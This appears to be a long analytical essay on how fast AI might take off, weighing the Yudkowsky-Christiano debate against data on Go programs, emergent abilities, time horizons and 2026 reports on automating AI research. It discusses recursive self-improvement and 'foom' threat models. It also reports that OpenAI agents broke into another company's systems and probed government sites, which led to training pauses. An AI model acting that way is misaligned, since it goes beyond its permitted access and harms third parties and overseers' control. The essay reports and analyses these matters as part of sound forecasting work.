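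Bensinger agreed that the first AGI would be poor compared with later ones. But the argument requires the first AGI to be unimpressive compared with the best earlier systems that weren't AGI, and he could think of no physical mechanism that would guarantee that. He compared this to hearing from aliens in 1800 that new physics would one day allow a bomb to destroy a city. To estimate how much more damage the bomb might do, one would want to know the physics. The modest effects of the first steam engine and the first telescope would be almost irrelevant.

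Shah thought the historical record should still set the starting estimate. If one in twenty past technologies had made an immediate and enormous difference, he would start by giving the next one a 5% chance of doing so, then adjust as he learned more. He compared this to guessing whether a stranger called Alice keeps a fake skeleton at home. Most people don't, so one should doubt that she does, but raise the estimate on learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. The "totally new physics" in Bensinger's example is a similar reason to raise the estimate. Shah saw no such reason for AI, because he didn't think the human brain was a different kind of thing from the neural networks people were already building.

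Richard Ngo suggested that history could be useful even if bombs and brains have nothing in common. In his view, it shows that people tend to exaggerate how different a new technology will be, and that great leaps of insight are rare, so AGI is more likely to come by a route that doesn't need one. Bensinger replied that neither fact helps predict how powerful the bomb will be.

An episode from the Manhattan Project supports Bensinger on this. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated how quickly burning nitrogen would lose its heat, rather than relying on the record of earlier weapons, and concluded that the fire would go out. They could do this because they had a good theory of nuclear reactions. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, so Bensinger's argument gives a reason to distrust the historical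 base rate without supplying a better number.

Bensinger instead used one known case, human intelligence, because he thought of AGI as a new version of whatever lets humans do chemistry and physics. He said that worrying about how rarely inventions take over the world, when the invention is a new kind of human, was like going into a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. He could understand someone who gave Yudkowsky's scenario 25%, or who rejected it because they had a detailed account of how existing methods would lead to AGI. He couldn't see how the efficiency of the AI industry alone could bring it down to 5%. Shah said that even this efficiency might not be needed, because if sudden impact has been rare in many fields, there is probably a common reason, and people can rely on the pattern before they know the reason.

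## How the choice of measure makes progress look smooth or sudden

To say how often technology jumps, one must first choose what to measure. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about this even for Go, the AI example they argued in most detail. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo's victories should have surprised anyone who expected smooth progress. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump, and on 21 September 2021 he tried to work out its size.

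### How far ahead of trend was AlphaGo?

Go programs have Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another. A player rated 200 points higher should win about 76% of games, and one rated 400 points higher about 91%. Christiano thought the best programs had been gaining about 200 points a year before DeepMind took up the game. DeepMind rated AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the old rate. It took about five, so AlphaZero was about 11 years ahead of the earlier trend.

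He then subtracted at least two years because AlphaZero ran on better hardware, and a little more because programs that train against themselves tend to get inflated ratings. That left seven to nine years. In a note added to the log, he raised his final guess to ten. He had first estimated five or six that morning, so the jump looked nearly twice as large after he went through the figures.

DeepMind's publications support the 3,200-point figure. The system Christiano called AlphaZero was actually AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives ratings for it and its predecessors. A chart in Silver and Hassabis's *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) puts Crazy Stone, one of the strongest earlier programs, at about 1,900.

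| Program | Date of its best-known result | Elo | Lead over Crazy Stone, in years at 200 Elo a year | AI chips used in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | before AlphaGo | about 1,900 | 0 | none |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 6 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 9 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 15 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 16 | 4 TPUs |

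The starting date is less certain. Crazy Stone's rating comes from *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), in which Silver, Huang and colleagues ran a tournament against the strongest programs then on sale. If they used a 2015 edition of Crazy Stone, the whole gap opened in two years, and AlphaGo Zero was about 14 years ahead of a trend drawn from that program.

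Christiano's deduction for hardware is reasonable for the first AlphaGo. The version that ran on many machines won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, which is worth about 210 Elo points, or one year of progress. But AlphaGo Zero played on one machine with four TPUs, Google's own AI chips, while the version that beat Lee Sedol used 48, so more hardware during play can't explain Zero's improvement over that version.

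The deduction for self-play may count the same correction twice. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues already included matches against two human professionals, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, when calculating AlphaGo's ratings, because the ratings would otherwise be unrealistically high. Those matches anchor only the ratings of the two oldest versions, so the later ratings could still be inflated.

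Games against other programs provide a separate check on the early part of the jump. The single-machine AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone four free moves at the start and still won 77% of the time. One amateur rank is worth about 230 points, and if each free move is worth about one rank, the handicap and win rate together imply a gap of roughly 1,100 points. Adding 210 points for the many-machine version gives about 1,300, close to the 1,244 in the table.

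So ten years is a fair estimate, though it is about the smallest lead that AI Impacts counted as a jump. Christiano had said that AlphaGo was only slightly early in beating the best humans. But on his own trend, a program as strong as AlphaGo Lee was due in about 2021, five years after it won. He later agreed that he had understated how early it was.

### Why Go moved so fast

Christiano said progress in Go had jumped because hardly anyone had been working on it. Crazy Stone was mostly the work of one programmer, Rémi Coulom, while the first AlphaGo paper has 20 authors and DeepMind could use Google's computers. A large laboratory had entered a field of very small teams and made many years of progress at once. Christiano said that machine translation, image recognition and self-driving cars, which had far more people working on them, had improved through long, steady work without big jumps.

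Chess is a good test of this because programmers had been improving chess engines for decades. In 2017 DeepMind applied a more general version of AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and played 100 games against Stockfish, then the leading engine. DeepMind's program won 28 games and drew the rest, a lead of about 100 Elo points. Much the same method had gained over 3,000 points in Go.

But chess is also easier for older methods. Silver and colleagues report about 35 legal moves in a typical chess position and about 250 in Go. Programmers had also found good rules for judging chess positions, which nobody had managed for Go. DeepMind's networks could judge Go positions, so progress in Go may have needed a new idea as well as more money. Frequent draws between top chess engines also make any lead look smaller in Elo.

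Some of DeepMind's gains did come from single design choices. The AlphaGo Zero team tested the parts of their system separately and found that a newer type of network added over 600 points and that merging two networks into one added about 600 more. Each change gave as much improvement as three years at the old rate, and the team was already well funded.

The same advance looks quite different on other measures. The best published network before AlphaGo predicted an expert's next move 44% of the time, and AlphaGo's network did so 57% of the time. Silver and colleagues found that small gains in accuracy made a large difference to playing strength. During training, AlphaGo Zero's strength rose smoothly from random play, passing AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, but only people watching the training run would have seen that gradual rise.

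### Yudkowsky's objection to hindsight

Christiano had first given his estimate in "stones", the unit Go players use for handicaps. Yudkowsky worried that somebody had searched past data for a unit that made AlphaGo look predictable. Going from strong amateur to top professional in four years seemed to him an enormous leap. Christiano explained that by a stone he meant a fixed number of Elo points. This resolved the technical complaint about the unit, but not the broader worry that the measure had been picked in hindsight.

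Yudkowsky complained that people can always find a trend line that fits what happened. He didn't recall AI researchers announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that they were about to beat professionals. Skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and he admitted he hadn't disagreed. He expected that if the world ended as he predicted and anyone survived, somebody would fit a curve to the last three years and say that nothing had departed from the trend.

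His best example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that a humanlike mind needed ten trillion operations a second. Moravec extended the trend in computing and expected $10 million supercomputers to reach that speed before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to reach it by 2030. The hardware arrived early, with Virginia Tech building a machine of about that speed for about $5 million in 2003 and graphics cards under $1,000 exceeding it in 2017.

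The date Moravec predicted for human-level AI is less clear. Yudkowsky remembered a forecast for about 2010, which failed. Christiano read the book as predicting human-level AI around 2030, which in 2021 still looked like one of the better forecasts of its time. Cotra thought Moravec had meant the later date, because people would need cheap computers to experiment with. Yudkowsky replied that such ambiguities let people choose afterwards whichever version turned out right. Christiano granted that there was little reason in advance to care about the price of a personal computer.

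Yudkowsky also told a story about the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had projected the falling price of a computer as powerful as a human brain out to 2045. Yudkowsky asked him whether superintelligence might shift the graph. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence was how the graph would stay on trend.

World output was his example of a measure that stays smooth because it adds together so many industries, each with its own bottlenecks, that a revolution in one of them barely changes the total. In a case he described that day, the production of computing power is 2.5% of the economy and quadruples. That could be a large part of an AI takeoff, yet it would add only about 7.5% to world output. This is a good objection to using output to detect sudden progress in AI, but it doesn't show that the progress will be sudden.

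Christiano replied that he hadn't drawn his Go graph with hindsight, since it dated from 2014, and that extending trends had worked "extraordinarily well" compared with other ways of forecasting. To judge a prediction's chances, he would first ask whether it extended a trend and how far into the future it went. Yudkowsky agreed that the method had worked for solar panels and for Moravec's chip forecasts, but he thought it failed when some other curve that nobody had graphed started to matter.

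### Telling a trend from a fitted line

A forecaster can answer the charge of hindsight by fixing the measure, including who runs the test and on what hardware, before the result is known. The forecaster also has to state in advance which years are used to fit the trend, which years it is supposed to cover, and how far a result can stray from it before it counts as a break.

Christiano's graph met the first condition and part of the second. Someone in 2014 who used it to forecast the best program's rating, starting from 1,900 in 2012, would have predicted about 2,900 for late 2017. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. That counts as a break under any tolerance of less than 11 years, or less than about eight after Christiano's deductions. So the graph showed a real trend, and AlphaGo broke it. Christiano could fairly say that a neglected field was a likely place for a break, but that was a separate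 argument from the one about trends.

Such a test also requires Yudkowsky to say roughly how many trends, across many fields, he expects to break upwards. He said he couldn't have named Go in advance and would have had to bet on a whole collection of trends.

### From GPT-2 to emergent abilities

The same problem arose with language models. Yudkowsky asked how Christiano would measure progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether the numbers would reflect the qualitative change many people had felt. Christiano answered that a hundredfold increase in spending was large, and that GPT-3 was still really dumb.

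OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reports both smooth and sudden progress, depending on the measure. Language models are usually measured by loss, which is lower the better they predict the next word. Loss fell along a smooth curve, by about 20% for every hundredfold increase in computing power. Arithmetic improved much more suddenly. The second-largest GPT-3 model added two-digit numbers correctly about half the time, and the largest almost always did.

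They also disagreed about how much single inventions had contributed. Yudkowsky counted the transformer as a real innovation, though he said he wouldn't have predicted its importance. Christiano thought a carefully tuned LSTM, the older design, was only about three times less efficient than a transformer. On that estimate, the transformer contributed perhaps a year or two of ordinary progress.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained transformers and the design they replaced at several sizes. They found that the transformer's advantage grew with computing power, which suggests that the measured gain depends on the size of the models compared. They also estimated that the switch to transformers accounts for most of the gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. That estimate supports Yudkowsky's view that a single design can matter a great deal.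 But the advantage was small in small models and grew as developers scaled them up, which is how Christiano expected inventions to behave.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance and then rose steeply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the models' answers.

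Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right independently with probability p. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the expected score is p to the tenth power. As p rises from 60% to 80% to 95%, the score goes from under 1% to 11% to 60%. If the test gives credit for each correct digit, the expected score is p, which rises steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, one of which gives credit only for an exact match.

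That result weakens the case for hidden thresholds inside the models, but the effects can still be sudden because a partly correct output may be useless, as with a bank transfer that has only eight of ten digits right. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2021 when he called self-driving cars that handle 99% of road situations almost worthless economically.

The dispute has since turned mostly into research on prediction. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found some tasks on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. OpenAI had already predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues gave smaller models extra training on a task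 and used the results to predict when larger models would start to succeed without it. Their predictions reached models trained with about four times as much computing power. At the rate computing power has grown in recent years, that is often less than a year's warning.

### Three measures of the same models

By 2026 there was much better data than in 2021, but different measures of the same models still gave different impressions.

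Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one Capabilities Index. Its article *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists scores of about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and about 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Its page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists a score of 167 for that model in September 2026. The best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, and has kept roughly that pace since.

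This is mostly the sort of graph Christiano expected. But an index of many tests hides a jump in one of them, just as world output hides a revolution in one industry. The index's units are also arbitrary, so a straight line doesn't show that AI's usefulness grows by equal amounts.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures time horizons instead. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled human would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports doubling times that depend heavily on where the trend starts.

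| Data included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6 times |
| since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

All three lines look smooth on a graph where each step up the axis is a doubling. But extending the last line by one year gives horizons nearly five times longer than extending the first. METR later corrected its method, which cut recent horizons by up to 20%. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimated a doubling time of about four months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

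METR had also published an earlier version of its trend in March 2025, which allows a nearly fair test. The doubling time was then about seven months, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. At that rate, the best model should have reached about three hours by February 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, at about 12 hours, with a wide margin of error. That is four times the forecast length, but it put the model just over a year ahead of the trend, a far smaller lead than AlphaGo's. METR had warned that the recent pace looked faster, so the departure from the trend wasn't a complete surprise.

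Progress looks most sudden on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules players have to work out for themselves. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. A rise that large in under six months resembles what Yudkowsky described, and nobody could have plotted the trend beforehand because the test was new.

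The same three scores also fit a smooth line when converted to odds, which are about 1 to 199, 1 to 2.3 and 1.7 to 1. The odds rose 86-fold in about four months and then almost fourfold in six weeks, so in both periods they roughly tripled each month. A gradualist could call that steady progress, but Yudkowsky was complaining about this kind of curve, and someone who tries enough scales will usually find one that puts three points on a straight line.

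The jump is also exaggerated because the designers chose tasks that existing systems did badly on, so any improvement had to start near zero. Scores depend heavily on the software around the model, too. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard setup and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that used features designed by OpenAI to manage the model's working memory. The first figure is the one comparable with earlier models' scores.

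Epoch and METR both found that the trend bent upward around 2024, which is awkward for Christiano because anyone extending the older trend would have forecast too little progress. He can say that he always expected acceleration, but a prediction that progress will be smooth and also speed up fits many different graphs unless it includes a date and a rate.

The change in slope also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's view. No single model jumped far above the rest, and large, closely watched companies produced the gains over many releases. A new way of training models to reason probably caused part of the bend, which fits his emphasis on new ideas. But the method spread through the leading companies within months, and the economy was still running normally two years later. Christiano could explain the bend better if AI was already speeding up AI research by then, but test scores can't show whether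 it was.

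## Whether AI speeds up AI research before it can improve itself alone

Christiano expected AI to get better at AI research as gradually as at everything else. In Yudkowsky and Christiano he predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would make programming much faster well before any system could end the world. If he was right, AI will speed up human research before it can do the research alone, and people will be able to see the pace rise. Yudkowsky would not have been surprised by a powerful prototype whose earlier versions had not automated much AI research, either because they weren't good enough or because large companies hadn't adopted them.

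### The crossover model

Suppose human researchers, working without AI, need twelve months to double how much research AI can do. Suppose also that AI and human researchers are perfect substitutes, so total research is the sum of what each produces. As AI improves, total research grows and each doubling takes less time than the last.

| AI's research, as a multiple of the humans' | Total research | Time until AI's research doubles again |
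|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1.125 | 10.7 months |
| 1/4 | 1.25 | 9.6 months |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 8 months |
| 1 (the crossover point) | 2 | 6 months |
| 2 | 3 | 4 months |
| 4 | 5 | 2.4 months |
| 8 | 9 | 1.3 months |

At the crossover point, the field moves only twice as fast as it would with humans alone. Reaching that point from the first row takes about 28 months, and the pace rises throughout. Runaway acceleration in AI research follows over roughly the next 15 months, if nothing else limits it.

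Christiano used rounder numbers. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he described one-year doublings while humans do the work, then doublings of six months and three months once AI takes over. His sequence ignores AI's help before the takeover and human help after it. The series 12 + 6 + 3 + … adds up to 24 months, the last 12 of them after the takeover. Ten doublings after the takeover would make AI's research about a thousand times larger, and the last five would take about eleven days. Chip shortages or the time needed for experiments would presumably slow this growth before then, so the model describes the start of takeoff better than the end.

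In his main argument, Christiano asked Yudkowsky why AI should overtake humans only once it could double its ability in ten seconds, when an AI that needed a year would already be keeping up with them. He thought culture had also overtaken biological evolution gradually. Yudkowsky asked when exactly in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as natural selection.

The halving also depends on every doubling taking the same amount of research. Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so later doublings should take more. If each doubling takes m times as much research as the one before, and AI does all of it, each doubling lasts m/2 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the pace of later doublings varies greatly with m.

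| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | First three doublings, in months | Time for the whole series |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 6, 3, 1.5 | 12 months |
| 1.4 times | 6, 4.2, 2.9 | 20 months |
| 1.8 times | 6, 5.4, 4.9 | 5 years |
| 2 times | 6, 6, 6 | no end |
| 2.5 times | 6, 7.5, 9.4 | no end |

So AI could take over all of AI research and progress might still not accelerate. It would if m were below 2.

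Researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, have tried to estimate this. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models what happens when AI fully automates the work of improving AI software while the supply of chips stays fixed. It estimates that software efficiency doubles between 0.4 and 3.6 times for each doubling of the total research ever done, with a middle value of 1.2. In the terms of the table, each doubling of efficiency would take between 1.2 and 5.7 times as much research as the last, with a middle value of 1.8, so the range covers both an explosion and a slowdown.

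They estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. These are guesses built on other guesses. They also expected full automation to make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster at first, whereas in Christiano's simple version the field is moving only twice as fast when AI takes over. An AI company can run many copies of a model, so by the time AI can do every part of the research, its total output may be far above that of the human staff.

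Davidson's earlier model of the whole economy has a longer lead-up to superhuman AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI in this model takes about three years to go from 20% to 100% of human jobs, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Scott Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski.

### When AI and humans need each other

Christiano thought AI was unlikely to substitute perfectly for humans. He expected humans and AI together to outperform AI alone for some time, because each would be good at things the other did badly (economists call such inputs complements).

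Suppose research output is the square root of the product of human work and AI work. If human work stays fixed, a hundredfold increase in AI work raises output only tenfold, and without humans there is no output. The field speeds up early because even a mediocre AI makes researchers more productive. But AI has to get much better before it can do without them, and by then humans and AI together are making fast progress. There is therefore more warning if human and AI work are complements than if they are substitutes, as in the table. Christiano told Cotra that he would still disagree with Yudkowsky even if there were no complementarity.

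The most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible combined perfect substitutes with earlier AI systems that had hardly affected the physical economy. AI would then run through its software improvements before anyone had built many new factories. He thought this unlikely but coherent. Human investment could also soar just before the end, as it did in Go when a big company took over from a few hobbyists. That would shorten the one-year doublings and make takeoff even faster.

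Yudkowsky tested the idea of a combined speed-up with awkward cases. In one, engineers use an old-fashioned narrow algorithm to lay out a computer chip, and the chip lets a researcher write a paper in one month instead of two. He asked whether that would count as AI doubling the speed of research. Christiano said it would count only if the whole field moved twice as fast. Yudkowsky replied that if a human gatekeeper became the main bottleneck, the doubling could never happen, so on Christiano's theory there could be no foom. Christiano agreed that in such a world he would have been wrong.

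This is a gap in the crossover model. A gatekeeper slows down a team of humans and AI but need not slow down an AI working without one. If people insist on reading every line of code an AI writes, the field might run at 1.5 times its old speed while the AI could manage 20 times alone. The pace of research would then greatly understate how close AI was to taking over the research, and it would jump when somebody stopped checking the code. Christiano had allowed for a hard takeoff by this route, but he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely such a gap in speed was.

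By 2026 the companies were themselves deciding when to hold AI back. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause that summer in part of the company's training of new models, after its agents had broken into another company's systems. In September the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company had paused training again. Short pauses like these leave little capacity unused, but if a company kept its best model out of its own research for a year, progress could jump when it started using the model.

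Yudkowsky also doubted his own impressions of the speed of AI progress. He felt that progress had been faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but said that if a stern sceptic asked him what had been faster, he would answer "I dunno". This difficulty in measuring speed makes the model hard to test, and it also affects the evidence from 2026. It doesn't refute the model, because a crossover could happen even if nobody can plot it.

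### The neutron analogy

Christiano had written in his essay that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that simple models of feedback don't behave so smoothly, and pointed to the "very huge gap" between neutron multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001. This factor is the k of Fermi's pile, which sustains a chain reaction once k passes 1.

| k | Neutrons left from 1 after 1,000 generations | After 10,000 generations |
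|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 1.001 | 2.7 | about 22,000 |

A 0.2% difference in k grows to a sevenfold difference after a thousand generations and a nearly five-hundred-million-fold difference after ten thousand. If an AI's improvements to itself lead to further improvements in the same way, a small change in design could determine whether those improvements die out or keep compounding.

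But these figures describe a pile that starts with some neutrons and gets no more. In AI research, human researchers are a steady outside source of new ideas. A pile with a steady source settles at 1/(1 − k) times the level of the source, as long as k is below 1.

| k | Total output, as a multiple of the source | Share that comes from the chain reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
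| 0.9 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99% |

Human research corresponds to the neutron source, and the research that AI adds corresponds to the chain reaction. AI's contribution equals the human one at k = 0.5, so Christiano's crossover point comes well before Yudkowsky's threshold. By k = 0.9, research moves ten times as fast as it would with humans alone. Fermi's team in Chicago used this effect to predict which layer of the pile would start a self-sustaining reaction, by measuring the rising neutron count as they added each layer.

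The warning is only useful if k rises slowly from 0.5 to 1. A pile also takes about 1/(1 − k) generations to reach its new level, so if k changes quickly, it can pass 1 before the level has risen enough to give warning. If a new kind of AI took k from 0.1 to 1.1 in one step, research would have been going only 11% faster than normal beforehand. Yudkowsky's core of generality would have to cause a jump like this. His neutron figures show what happens on either side of a threshold, but not how abruptly AI will cross it.

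Crossing the threshold also needn't lead to fast growth. At k = 1.001, output takes 693 generations to double. That is under 12 minutes if a generation lasts one second, but more than 170 years if it lasts three months, a plausible time for training a large model. Fermi's pile had a k of about 1.0006, and its output doubled about every two minutes because a small fraction of its neutrons emerge some seconds late. That gave his team plenty of time to shut it down. In an atomic bomb, k is much higher and a generation lasts about ten billionths of a second.

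Yudkowsky argued that once somebody has a working artificial mind, they can make it a hundred times larger with a hundred times as many chips, and it can run some thoughts ten thousand times as fast. It could then do more thinking than people had put into designing it, and so design a much better one. If he was right, the loop could be fast, with k starting well above 1 and generations short. The argument is much stronger if the first working mind needs few chips. If it needs most of the chips its makers own, they can't quickly add a hundred times as many.

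### How long the first self-improving AI would take

On 21 September 2021 Christiano suggested measuring, for any given AI, how long it would take to foom if people left it to improve itself. He expected this "time to foom" to fall along a fairly smooth curve, perhaps halving each year. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI needing two years would come before one needing two hours. But to finish first, the slower AI would have to come more than two years earlier, and he didn't accept that it clearly would.

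At Christiano's guess of one halving a year, going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, or 13 years. The two-year AI would have finished 11 years before the two-hour AI existed. If somebody starts each AI as soon as it is available, the first to finish will be the one whose time to foom is about 1.44 times the halving period, which here is 17 months. Earlier AIs take so long that this one overtakes them, and later ones aren't fast enough to make up for their later start. For a one-day foom to finish first on a smooth curve, time to foom would have to be halving every 17 hours.

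Yudkowsky's answer is that the curve may not start smoothly. He said that GPT-3 wouldn't foom even if it had 2^30 (about a billion) times longer to think. Christiano agreed that GPT-3 would just keep producing web pages. He distinguished between an AI being intelligent enough to foom and being inclined to, and thought that the minimum intelligence for the idea to make sense was probably not hard to reach. He wasn't claiming that anyone had built such a system. It would have been a large engineering project, and nobody would bother because the result would be uselessly slow. Cotra preferred to ask how much it would cost to build something that fooms in a given time, and suggested that the figure was then quadrillions of dollars and falling.

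She then suggested that both men expected time to foom to be infinite for weak systems and finite for strong ones, but disagreed about the first finite value. Yudkowsky expected the time to drop from infinity to quite a small number, and Christiano expected it to drop to a large number and then keep falling. Christiano called this "probably the main important disagreement". If the first finite value is fifty years, human researchers will improve AI much faster than it can improve itself, and AI will keep helping them until it can improve itself as fast as they can improve it. If the first finite value is a week, there is no such period, even if everything else has improved smoothly.

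The diagnosis explains why evidence of steady progress moved Yudkowsky so little. A system can get better at a thousand tasks while its time to foom stays infinite. One sign of such a system is that it stops making progress when left to work alone for longer. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reported something like this in a comparison of AI agents and human experts on the same machine-learning research problems. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the humans. With eight hours the humans were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Models newer than those 2024 ones keep going for much longer, but a model can work usefully for even a month and still run out of good ideas before it has improved itself.

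Late in the same day's session, Christiano said he expected GPT-5 to foom if somebody asked it to, but slowly. He meant a model two steps beyond GPT-3, with no particular design in mind. OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in August 2025. A year later, the leading companies still described people as directing their research, so nobody had yet observed a finite time to foom.

### What outside researchers have measured

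The best-known experiment on AI and programming found that programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025), 16 programmers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI on each one. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%.

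METR reported in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that many programmers in its follow-up trial no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of them said they held back tasks for that reason. On the remaining tasks, people from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Neither result was clearly different from no effect. METR thought the true saving was probably larger, because the missing tasks were likely to be the ones where AI helped most. The trials therefore suggest that AI went from slowing programmers down to speeding them up within about a year, but they no longer show by how much.

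Faster programming also doesn't produce proportionally more finished software. MIT Sloan's article *AI Boosts Worker Productivity — But Does That Translate to Final Outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. We would expect this if AI and humans are complements and the remaining human work limits how fast software is finished. However, these were ordinary software projects. An AI laboratory may be better at reorganising its work around its own models, but it may also be more constrained by the number of chips it has for experiments.

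In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, with a model from OpenAI, had much the same outcome. Two cases are very few, but they fit the other evidence that AI had become good at carrying out experiments before it was good at judging which results were worth having.

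This fits poorly with one of Christiano's more specific predictions. In Christiano and colleagues, he said he did not expect automated researchers to be able to do the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input until world output had doubled within a four-year period. Agents in 2026 that can do all the engineering for a new paper are at least close to that, and the world economy is nowhere near doubling in four years. He could reply that a researcher also has to choose and interpret the experiments, and that the agents did this badly.

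### What the companies report about themselves

The companies' own figures are far more dramatic. Anthropic (2026), in *When AI Builds Itself*, put Claude's share of the code merged into its systems at over 80% in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, is meant to measure responsibility rather than lines of code. By that index, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, with humans supervising. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. METR's first trial showed that even careful people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them.

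Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. This is consistent with the index, because the crossover model predicts that the pace doubles only when AI's share of the research reaches one half. If AI contributes 26%, the total is 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times what the humans contribute. That estimate is probably too high, since leading a piece of work under supervision isn't the same as producing its full value. On the other hand, Claude also assists with much of the work that it doesn't lead.

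The speed of the rise is harder to fit with Christiano's view. Going from under 1% to 26% in six months means AI's contribution, relative to the humans', doubled at least five times. In his simple model, it doubles about once a year at this stage. But the index only counts work that Claude is good enough to lead. If many kinds of task reach that standard in the same few months, the index can jump while Claude's help grows steadily, just as a test that requires perfect answers makes gradual learning look sudden.

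OpenAI announced in *Research Acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI Just Hit a Milestone on the Road to Self-Improving AI* (2026), humans had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". This is fair if he means that AI now does a good deal of the work of building its successors, but AI does not yet carry out each round of improvement by itself.

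In *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Epoch's index of AI capabilities gives the sceptics some support, because the best score was still rising in 2026 at about the same rate as it had since 2024. Spending on chips and researchers had grown enormously over that period, and AI was now contributing to the research as well. If all of that was needed to keep progress steady, improvements must be getting harder to find, which points to the lower rows of the table of doublings. The index can't settle this, though, because its units are arbitrary.

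The sequence so far is closer to what Christiano described. AI has become useful for AI research by stages, inside the largest and best-funded companies, while humans still lead most of the work. Yudkowsky told him in 2021 that AI doing all of AI research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, "hence doesn't happen". That prediction still stands, because AI doesn't yet do all of the research, and his view never ruled out a period of partial help. One of Christiano's warning signs has also partly appeared. He said that giant projects in which a company like Google automated itself, without big economic effects outside, would suggest that Yudkowsky was right. AI companies now earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so the outside effects aren't small, but they are much smaller than Christiano expected alongside automated research.

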